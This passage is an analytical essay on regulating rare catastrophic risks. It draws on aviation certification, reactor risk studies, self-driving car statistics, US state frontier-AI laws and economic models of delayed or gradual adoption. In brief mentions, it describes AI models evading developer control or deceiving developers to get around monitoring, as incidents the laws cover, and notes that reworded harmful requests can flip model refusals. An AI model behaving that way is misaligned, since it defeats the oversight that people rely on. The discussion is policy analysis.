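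Howell has good reason to doubt that a risk assessment can list every way an AI system might cause harm. The proposed alternative, compensation and insurance, is weaker for catastrophes. Compensation requires a company that can pay and surviving victims to receive the money, and an insurer must estimate the risk before setting a premium. Some precautions require less knowledge than either method. Engineers can limit how many people a failure could affect, keep a working way to shut a system down, and expand its use in stages without first working out every way it might fail.

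## Setting a target for rare failures and testing whether it is met

After deciding how much a catastrophe matters, a regulator must set a limit on how often it may happen and then find out whether a real machine meets that limit. Decades ago, aviation regulators set theirs at one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer has confirmed by testing that an aircraft meets this limit, because the test would take about 340,000 years with one aircraft.

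### Where one in a billion came from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its foreign counterparts require any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely to be "extremely improbable." In practice, that means no more than once in a billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour.

The number came from the accident record and one large assumption. Airliners of the time had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems, such as the hydraulics and flight controls, caused roughly a tenth of them. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021), an article for the International Federation of Airworthiness, explains the remaining steps. Officials aimed for less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. They then assumed that a large aircraft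 has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the allowed accident rate equally among them.

The 100 is a round guess. If a newer aircraft has 1,000 such conditions and each just meets its limit, the accident rate will be ten times what officials wanted. The overall goal was close to the rate airliners were already achieving. Officials were mostly asking manufacturers not to make safety worse as aircraft grew more complicated, and they didn't derive the goal from any theory of how many deaths passengers ought to accept. Regulators of a new technology can't set a target this way because they have no accident record to start from.

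The FAA combines its numerical target with other rules. Its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), separately requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely engineers think that failure is. The guidance also exempts some emergency exit equipment from the probability calculation. Evacuations vary so much that the FAA cannot work out how likely a dangerous failure is, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

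### How AI laws define a catastrophe

Lawmakers who wrote the first American statutes on frontier AI specified how large a catastrophe is, but not how often one may happen. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's law in a public database, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

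- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act has a nearly identical definition, which appears in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). California's law is already in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

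The figure of 50 people is a political choice. An analysis for the California State Assembly gave the figure in an earlier draft as 100. The British limit for industrial accidents also starts from 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency. The American laws describe the required likelihood only with the word "material". Suppose two developers each estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that their model will help somebody kill more than 50 people. One could treat the risk as material and the other could dismiss it, because neither statute sets a probability threshold.

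Both laws require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but let them choose those thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several definitions every year, including that of a frontier model but not that of catastrophic risk. Leaving the frequency out is defensible, because if nobody can measure how often a model will cause a catastrophe, a legal limit may only encourage companies to invent an estimate that meets it.

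Congress could still change this arrangement. As of late November 2026, the federal government had tried to override state AI laws only through measures other than a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, although one of its sponsors now proposes to let stricter state laws stand.

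### Whether AI should have a numerical limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers what setting a numerical limit on risk would mean. A risk threshold limits the probability of a stated harm. For example, a company might decide that releasing a model may add at most 0.01% to the chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon. A capability threshold names an ability, such as guiding a beginner through the production of a known pathogen, that obliges the developer to add safeguards if a model has it. Testers can check directly whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but its abilities are only a rough guide to how much harm will follow.

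One reason to set a risk threshold in advance is that a company then can't decide what it will tolerate after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching. A common threshold also helps the company spend safety money consistently across very different dangers. And it avoids locking in today's safeguards, because engineers can replace a safeguard with anything that keeps the risk low enough.

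But estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a general-purpose system has too many uses for anyone to trace them all. Someone must also decide how much danger a given benefit justifies. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit would give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. This would undermine much of the discipline a limit is supposed to impose, because a company that can no longer adjust its limit can adjust its estimate instead, and with so little data an outsider would struggle to prove it.

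As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies first choose a tolerable level of risk, then model the steps from a capability to a harm to find the capability at which the risk would become too high. Decisions about releasing an AI model would depend mainly on whether it had that capability, with risk estimates as one consideration among others. They also thought regulators had the most legitimacy to choose the tolerable level of risk.

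Governments and companies have since relied mostly on capability thresholds. In May 2024, 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define those thresholds by what a model can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, likewise calls for risk tiers defined by capabilities and makes risk estimates optional.

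*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of experts in Oxford, recommended sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards for each tier set in advance. It favored estimating probabilities wherever the data allow, describing scenarios where they don't, and using capability tests as a last resort. Cyberattacks looked the most promising subject for probabilities, because organizations already record them and because AI should cause small attacks on weak systems before it causes large ones on strong systems. Loss of control over an AI system was much harder to quantify. Probabilities are therefore easier to estimate for risks that resemble ordinary ones than for the catastrophes that made people want a limit in the first place.

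Caputo and colleagues also observe that the public bears the combined risk from all companies. If ten developers each keep the chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year, the public faces a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year. Aviation officials set a limit on the total risk and divided it by 100, but nobody has set such a limit for AI.

### The rule of three

If a machine runs for a long time without failing, a short calculation shows how strong the evidence is that its failure rate is below a set limit.

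Let the machine fail with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. A large p would make a clean record surprising. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time, so the largest p they can't rule out satisfies

e^(−np) = 0.05

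np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. The true probability may be much lower, but the record alone can't prove it. For example, fifty years without a dam burst rule out only yearly burst probabilities above about 6%, which is far too weak to show that the dam meets a target of 1 in 10,000.

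For a machine that runs continuously, the rule gives the testing time needed to support each target:

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

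A single failure during the test raises the test time required in the last row to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure, that the test resembles real use, and that the machine stays the same throughout. If engineers repair a fault halfway through, the earlier hours were, strictly speaking, spent testing a different machine.

### Why cleverer testing does not help

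This problem became urgent in the 1980s, when airliners began to depend on software for flight control. Two papers published in 1993 examined ways to overcome the arithmetic limits on testing and found that none worked.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that software has a failure rate because its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures do too. Some engineers had denied this because software doesn't wear out and always responds to the same input in the same way. Butler and Finelli also considered models that predict reliability from how quickly failures become rarer during debugging. Checking such a prediction against a one-in-a-billion target takes as long as the original test, because the faults that matter at that level appear about once in a billion hours.

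Redundancy seemed more promising, because if separate teams write three programs for the same job and the computer takes a majority vote, an error in one program does no harm. But the expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, on a million inputs. Several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring joint failures at the low rates aviation demands would require another impossible test.

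Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what somebody should believe after a successful test. Suppose you start with no idea of the failure rate and treat every value as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run for another x hours without one is

t / (t + x)

If x equals t, this probability is one half, so a system that has worked for a year has an even chance of working for another year. After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance that the system will survive the next billion hours is about 1 in 100,000.

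You can reach a more favorable answer by starting with a more favorable belief, perhaps because excellent engineers built the system or mathematicians proved part of it correct. Those are good reasons for some extra confidence. But to be confident in a billion hours after a test of 10,000, you must have had nearly all of that confidence before the test began, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to derive such an extreme number from good engineering practice. Software may still be that reliable, and some programs may contain no dangerous faults at all, but it is difficult to know which ones.

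### Self-driving cars

Cars are an easier case, because human drivers kill people far more often than airliner systems do. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

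Fleets have since grown large enough to cover the first of these distances. Waymo, which runs a taxi service in several American cities, had logged 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. The company estimates that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The company chose the method of comparison, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

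The record on deaths is much weaker evidence. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes in 127 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound would be 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Deciding which deaths to count is also awkward when there are so few. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. That death belongs in a count of all deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars, but not in a count of deaths those cars caused.

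We can reasonably expect a car that causes far fewer serious injuries to cause fewer deaths too. The inference is weaker for catastrophes, because a faulty update could reach every car in a fleet overnight, whereas human drivers don't all make the same mistake at once. Years of rare, separate crashes would give no warning of such an update. Human driving is also a lenient standard, since at 25 miles an hour its hourly death rate is about 270 times the rate that aviation allows for one catastrophic failure condition.

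### A certificate for neural networks

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose applying the aviation approach to AI. They argue that no major AI law or framework gives a number for acceptable risk or a technical method for checking that a system meets it. A public authority would set the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. Engineers would then test samples of the system's behavior and issue a certificate only if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

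The division of labor is the best part of the proposal. How often an automatic braking system should be allowed to fail to detect a pedestrian is a moral and political question, and developers now answer it privately through how they train and release their products. Under the scheme, the answer would be public, and anyone affected could challenge it. Another laboratory could also check the engineers' part by repeating the test without the developer's code.

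Levy and Perl illustrate the test with a braking system. Engineers take images in which a neural network has correctly recognized a pedestrian and add glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. For each altered image, they record the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the engineers can calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did in the sample. They average the results over many images and allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average.

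The example uses the aviation target of 10^-9 per hour, which is far too strict for this method. Even with a perfect result, getting Hoeffding's inequality down to an upper bound of δ with 99% confidence requires

n = ln(100) / (2δ²)

which is about 2.3 billion billion images when δ is 10^-9. At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. A formula better suited to rare failures needs only 4.6 billion images, but they must be independent samples of real driving. The example also leaves open how a failure rate per image becomes a failure rate per hour.

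Using a bell curve reduces the number of samples needed only by extending a pattern far beyond the data, where a fat tail would distort the estimate most. Levy and Perl cite checks of the method against exact calculations. For text with random typing errors, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true failure rate. That error is small when the rate is about 6%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of 10^-9.

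Levy and Perl acknowledge many of the limits. The scores for language models with typing errors often don't fit a bell curve, and then the formal guarantee fails. Sampling can miss a narrow weakness with catastrophic effects, and the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested range. Developers would have to repeat the test after every material update. The braking example is a demonstration on paper, and nobody has yet certified a real system this way. The test also starts from images that the network already gets right, so it measures how easily noise makes the network get them wrong and leaves out mistakes on ordinary images.

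For a target of one failure in 1,000, about 2.3 million images would be enough, which removes most of the difficulty of collecting a large enough sample. The proposal could work well for frequent and moderately harmful errors, such as a scanner missing tumors. For tail risks, it lets the public state a target but provides no practical way to show that a system meets it.

### Learning from near misses

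Regulators who can't test for a catastrophe directly can count the lesser failures that could lead to it. If a lesser failure happens often enough to measure, they can multiply its frequency by the chance that it turns into a catastrophe. Aviation regulators did something similar with engine shutdowns when they decided how far twin-engine airliners could fly from an airport.

The second number in that multiplication is usually a judgment, and people under pressure may judge it badly. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets on seven of the 24 earlier flights. Managers took the safe return of those flights as a sign that the seals had a safety margin. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while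 working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

Managers with better judgment would have found the same record alarming. If seals suffered damage on 7 flights in 24, and one damaged set in 20 burned through, NASA would lose a shuttle about once in 70 flights. The one in 20 is a guess, but the managers' figure would be right only if about one damaged set in 29,000 burned through.

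Precursors also help only if somebody outside the company hears about them. Under SB 53, developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or injury. Even if nobody is hurt, they must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The New York State Assembly's bill lists the same incidents. Regulators in both states will therefore hear about some near misses, but their count may miss thefts that haven't yet hurt anyone.

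Some catastrophes have no precursors, or have precursors that appear too late for anyone to respond. An absence of near misses is therefore good evidence of safety only if engineers know how the accident would develop and can explain why its early stages would be visible.

### Calculating the accident from its parts

A probabilistic risk assessment uses the rates of individual failures to estimate how often they would combine to cause an accident nobody has seen. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe in a reactor, and follow each one through the safeguards that should stop it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pump fails one time in 100, and the operators miss the problem one time in 10, then the reactor overheats once in a million years. The individual failures are common enough to measure, at least in principle, so the method seems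 to avoid the need for the 340,000-year test.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large assessment of this kind, estimated that an American reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Three years later, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody could tell whether its figures were too high or too low. The following year, a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted. Worldwide, at least five commercial reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, since Chernobyl had a very different design and the three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause, but it gives little reason to trust the original estimate to within a factor of five.

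An assessment includes only the sequences of events that somebody thought of, and it depends on assumptions about how people will react. Citing a 2011 source, Levy and Perl praise aviation's main software standard, DO-178, because no failure of software certified under it had caused an airliner to crash. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. The software did what its specification required, so the claim about DO-178 is still true if read narrowly. But Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. Congress later told the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA did so in its 2024 guidance.

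Probabilistic risk assessment is much better at comparing risks than at measuring them. The Reactor Safety Study drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. A small leak and operators' mistakes both contributed to the later accident at Three Mile Island. An engineer can use an assessment to find and replace a pump that accounts for most of the risk, even if the estimate of total risk is wrong by a factor of ten.

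### Long service with stable designs

Airliners are extremely safe, even though no test or calculation could have shown this in advance. To explain how, the sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2023) that manufacturers change their designs slowly, and that airlines then fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft for decades. Investigators study each accident in detail, and manufacturers correct the fault across the fleet. The main way engineers know a new airliner is safe is that it closely resembles an old one with a long record.

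A fleet of 5,000 similar airliners, each flying eight hours a day, accumulates about 15 million hours in a year. Roughly two years of flying is enough to support a claim that the fleet meets the overall goal of one system-caused accident in 10 million hours, but confirming a rate of one in a billion hours for a single failure condition would take two centuries. All the world's commercial reactors together have run for about 175 million hours, which the airline fleet would match in 12 years. Those reactors also differ widely from one another, and there have been only a handful of severe accidents to learn from. Downer concludes that nuclear regulators adopted aviation's language of tiny probabilities without the service record that makes it believable.

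This argument is a persuasive reason to trust airliners, but it helps little with a new technology. Much of the knowledge came from accidents that killed passengers on early jets, and a burst dam or an escaped pathogen is too destructive to learn from in that way.

A long record also loses value whenever the design changes. The 737 had been flying for about fifty years when the MAX entered service, but those years provided no evidence about software that the earlier models didn't have. Small changes matter even more where engineers can't predict a system's behavior from its design. In research that Levy and Perl cite, minor rewording of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

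### When the backups fail together

Common-cause failures, like the fire in the valve hall, have defeated backups even on airliners. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, but their pipes ran close together through the tail, and engine fragments disabled all three. The designers had thought losing all three so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it. The pilots steered with the two remaining engines as far as Sioux City, where 112 of the 296 people aboard died in the crash landing.

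Engineers often allow for common causes by assuming that a fixed share of failures will disable every copy of a component. If a safety valve fails once in 1,000 uses, and 5% of those failures affect all the valves, then all the valves fail together at least once in 20,000 uses, compared with once in a billion for three independent valves. Adding a fourth valve of the same kind barely helps. A different type of valve in another building could help much more, because fewer events would disable both types.

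Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a main system fails once in a million hours and its backup once in 100,000 hours. If mechanics check the backup every 10 hours, the chance of losing both is about one in 20 billion per hour. If they check it only every 10,000 hours, the backup will be broken about 5% of the time, and the chance of losing both rises to about one in 20 million per hour, which is 50 times aviation's limit.

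Aviation regulators were slow to close this gap. After four crashes killed 715 people between 1994 and 2001, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how officials certify critical systems in its *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006). An advisory group recommended consistent rules on hidden failures in 2010, and the FAA adopted them 14 years later in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The FAA admitted there that its existing regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of such combinations and include the necessary inspections in the aircraft's mandatory maintenance instructions.

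### Checking a claim that a failure is rare

A regulator, journalist or investor who hears that a catastrophic failure is "one in a million" can ask these questions:

1. **One in a million what?** A rate per hour, per use and per year can differ enormously. Multiply the rate by the total expected use to see how many failures the claim allows.
2. **How much failure-free use supports it?** Divide 3 by that amount. A company with 100,000 clean test runs can support a rate of 3 in 100,000. If it claims one in a million, the remaining factor of 30 comes from something other than the test.
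3. **Was it the same system?** Leave out results from earlier versions or easier conditions unless engineers can explain why they still apply.
4. **What would go wrong first?** Find out who counts those lesser failures and whether they must report them to anyone outside the company.
5. **What could defeat all the safeguards at once?** Look for shared locations, power supplies, software and assumptions, and ask when somebody last checked that each backup works.
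6. **Who made the estimate?** Ask what a higher number would have cost them, and whether an independent group has tried to reproduce it.

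## Choosing how strict the first rules should be

Without an accident record like the one aviation regulators started from, the first regulators of a new technology must decide how much use to allow before they know how dangerous it is. Their first rule may be too strict or too lenient, so it matters a great deal what they will learn while it is in force and whether they can still change course afterwards.

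### The main options

A ban that people obey prevents every accident the technology could cause, but it also prevents all the benefits and stops anyone from learning through use. If other countries don't join in, the work may move there. Winter and Bullock raise this objection to halting AI development in democracies, and add that powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. A ban makes most sense when the possible loss is enormous, people can get similar benefits some other way, and inspectors can detect violations.

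Requiring approval before use works fairly well for medicines, because a trial with a few thousand patients reveals the common side effects, but it works badly for tail risks, because no developer can test long enough to show that a catastrophe is sufficiently rare. A regulator must then either refuse everything or approve on weak evidence, and its approval may give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

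A regulator can instead allow the technology only in small quantities or in certain places, as American officials did in 1976 when they confined the riskier gene-splicing experiments to specially equipped laboratories. This limits the damage while still letting people learn about the technology, but it works only if the technology stays where people put it. A test reactor stays in place, but a living organism may spread, and anyone can copy an AI model once somebody has published its weights.

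Disclosure is much less burdensome. Winter and Bullock distinguish publishing information, which lets academics and journalists check it, from reporting it confidentially to a government, which can cover trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for the most advanced AI systems. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

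A disclosure rule doesn't stop a company from going ahead after it reports a danger. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

The last option is to write few rules now and build up the staff, laboratories and legal powers needed to write good ones later. Companies could still be sued in the meantime, but lawsuits do little to deter harms larger than a company can pay for. Because people would keep using the technology, this option depends on somebody noticing the danger before it does serious damage.

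### What waiting is worth

The economic argument for delay comes from work on wild land. A government that keeps a forest can still clear it next year, but it cannot undo the clearing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that keeping the forest has additional value if the government may later learn more about what the forest is worth. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision quasi-option value.

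The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose that using it is worth 10 a period for two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it will cause an irreversible loss of 200. Starting at once has an expected value of 20 − 0.1 × 200 = 0. If society waits for one period and learns whether the technology is safe, it will use it in the second period only if it is. Waiting gives up the first period's benefits but has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

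If society learns nothing while it waits, the chance of the loss is still 10% when the second period begins. Starting then is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so society should never start, and waiting is no better than a permanent ban. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, also concludes that delay gains nothing when further information cannot resolve people's ignorance.

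The best choice also depends on how likely the loss is:

| Chance of the loss | Value of starting now | Value of waiting and learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14 | 9.7 |
| 7% | 6 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 0 | 9 |

At 7%, the technology passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is still better. At 3%, starting now is better, even though the loss would be just as irreversible. The answer changes at a little over 5%. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann stress that irreversibility was never a sufficient reason to refuse in the original argument. Irreversibility counts against acting now, but the benefits may still outweigh it.

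Research is seldom conclusive. Suppose a study detects a real danger with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If society starts whenever the study finds nothing, waiting is worth 9 − 19(1 − d), which is 5.2 when d is 80%. When d is below about 53%, this value is negative, and society should not start even if the study finds nothing, so the study cannot change the decision. Anyone proposing a moratorium should therefore name the questions that researchers will answer during it and explain why the answers will be reliable enough to act on.

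Delay can also do permanent harm, as with climate change, and the value of the information gained may be modest. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. The prospect of better information also doesn't always justify more caution now. According to *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009), only a restricted class of preferences makes more caution the right response to the prospect of every kind of information.

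### Spreading a technology gradually

In a model with more than two periods, society can adopt a technology gradually. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model how quickly it should do so, with generative AI as their main example.

Their economy has many sectors, which all begin with an old technology. A new one improves faster but may have disastrous uses, and nobody knows at first whether it does. If a disaster is possible, it will happen at a random time, so each year without one makes people a little more confident that it never will. In their numerical example, people initially see a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and expect that, if it is, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. Their estimate of that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

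If the disaster happens, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some sectors can switch back and others are stuck. When the new technology suits all sectors equally, a sector should adopt it once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the yearly gain, where Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output under the new and old technologies. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is possible, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance of being stuck. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector, which is the old technology's future output plus the lasting damage. Here δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the two technologies' growth rates.

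As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the gain from the new technology grows. The least dangerous sectors meet the condition first and the most dangerous last. If every sector adopted at once and the disaster came, many could not go back. Gradual adoption lets society enjoy some of the benefits while its belief in the disaster declines. Under fairly weak assumptions, adoption should also begin slowly and speed up later.

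Surprisingly, faster growth in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. In the numerical example, damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that adopt the technology would be stuck with it. The last sector should adopt after about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, but after almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

There are two reasons to be more cautious with a faster-growing technology. First, damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a permanent loss is much larger. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at 1 a year has a total present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up relatively little of them. The faster technology should still enter its safest sectors sooner, after about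 9 years instead of 18 by the model's formula, because its yearly gain soon becomes large.

This result depends heavily on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which is only 0.2 percentage points in the faster case. If the discount rate is 5% and everything else stays the same, the formula gives about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster one, so fast growth then justifies quicker adoption overall. The general argument for gradual adoption is more robust, because it requires only that some sectors are more dangerous than others, that people learn over time, and that adoption is hard to undo.

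Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly, and sometimes in the wrong order, when they don't bear all the damage. A company that profits from spreading disinformation may be among the first to adopt a tool that society would want it to adopt last. A single tax on all users can slow adoption but cannot change the order. A regulatory sandbox, as they call it, can change the order by letting the less dangerous sectors adopt when they choose and barring the others until a set date. They prove that some sandbox always improves on no regulation if companies in every sector bear less than the full damage. But the regulator must know roughly which sectors are dangerous and keep a general-purpose product from moving between sectors.

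*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers regulators who don't know what companies have privately learned about a technology's safety. It recommends a quota on use that rises and falls with the regulator's own confidence that the technology is safe. This has a practical advantage over relaxing the rules on a fixed date, which can arrive without any new evidence.

In the model, quiet years are fairly strong evidence because the disaster, if possible, would occur after 20 years on average. For a disaster expected once in 1,000 years, 20 quiet years would lower the belief that it is possible only from 20% to 19.7%. A regulator that relaxed the rules on the example's timetable would then be acting on almost no evidence.

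### When people can learn only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's danger at the same rate however widely they use it, though they admit that people might learn more from actual use. Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction for wild land. A company can find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California only by drilling some wells, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without clearing the forest. They thought that learning without development was more commonly possible where the main uncertainty is about environmental harm. They agreed that the case for some development is stronger when only development can provide the information.

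The economist Joshua Gans applies this point to AI in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). He argues that if people discover harms through real use, faster adoption is generally better because the harms come to light sooner. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to schools and job losses among the harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. In a newspaper-style essay, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than a pause.

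The two-period example shows when such an experiment is worthwhile. Suppose only use can reveal the danger, and society tries the technology at a tenth of full scale. If benefits and harms shrink in proportion, the trial brings a benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 2. It also reveals whether the technology is dangerous, which makes the second period worth 9. The whole plan is therefore worth 8, while waiting without a trial is worth nothing.

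Now suppose that even a small trial could cause the full loss, as the release of a few self-spreading microbes might. The trial still brings a benefit of 1, but its expected loss is 20. Any loss has already happened by the second period, so full use brings 10 either way, and the plan is worth 1 − 20 + 10 = −9. A smaller trial would not help. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding whether to adopt AI, gives a similar warning from earlier research that reasoning about options requires a limit on how much the first step can lose.

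The trial must also be able to reveal the danger. A thousand uses will almost certainly not reveal a failure that occurs once in a million uses. Gans is therefore most convincing about common, reversible harms, such as a tutoring program that makes students lazy. For a rare catastrophe, a regulator can learn more from laboratory tests and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, which do not require millions of people to use it.

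When people learn from using a technology, and learn faster as its use expands, the best plan may be to expand use in small steps. Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) prove in *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* that small steps are best for an investor who cannot recover money already spent, under certain conditions on how fast learning speeds up. A regulator could similarly raise a limit on use each time the evidence improves.

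### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock would avoid burdensome rules on AI for now and spend heavily on the government's ability to write good ones. This approach, which they call radical optionality, rests on four assumptions: within ten years, AI may change the world as much as the industrial revolution did; nobody knows what such systems will do; governments will eventually have to oversee them; and building the capacity to do so takes years.

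They want governments to test models themselves, require outside audits, protect employees who report dangers, help companies guard their models' weights against theft, and pay enough to hire experts. They also favor rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, such as a model reaching a dangerous capability. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of the American equivalent, and they consider even that far too little.

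Their argument for spending "an almost unlimited amount of money" is weaker than their list of measures. They reason that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is worth its cost, because so much is at stake. That reasoning supports nearly every measure, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two. Experts' time is also limited, and an expert who spends a year on a useless program cannot spend it on a useful one.

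Their proposal also differs from keeping a forest, although both aim to preserve options. The government keeps its ability to regulate, but companies go on developing and selling the technology. In the two-period example, suppose use begins at once and, if the danger is real, an agency has probability s of spotting it after the first period and stopping use before the loss occurs. The plan is then worth 19s, not counting the cost of the agency. Because society also gets the first period's benefits, this beats waiting a period to learn the truth if s is above about 47%. If s is close to zero, the plan is worth about the same as starting without an agency.

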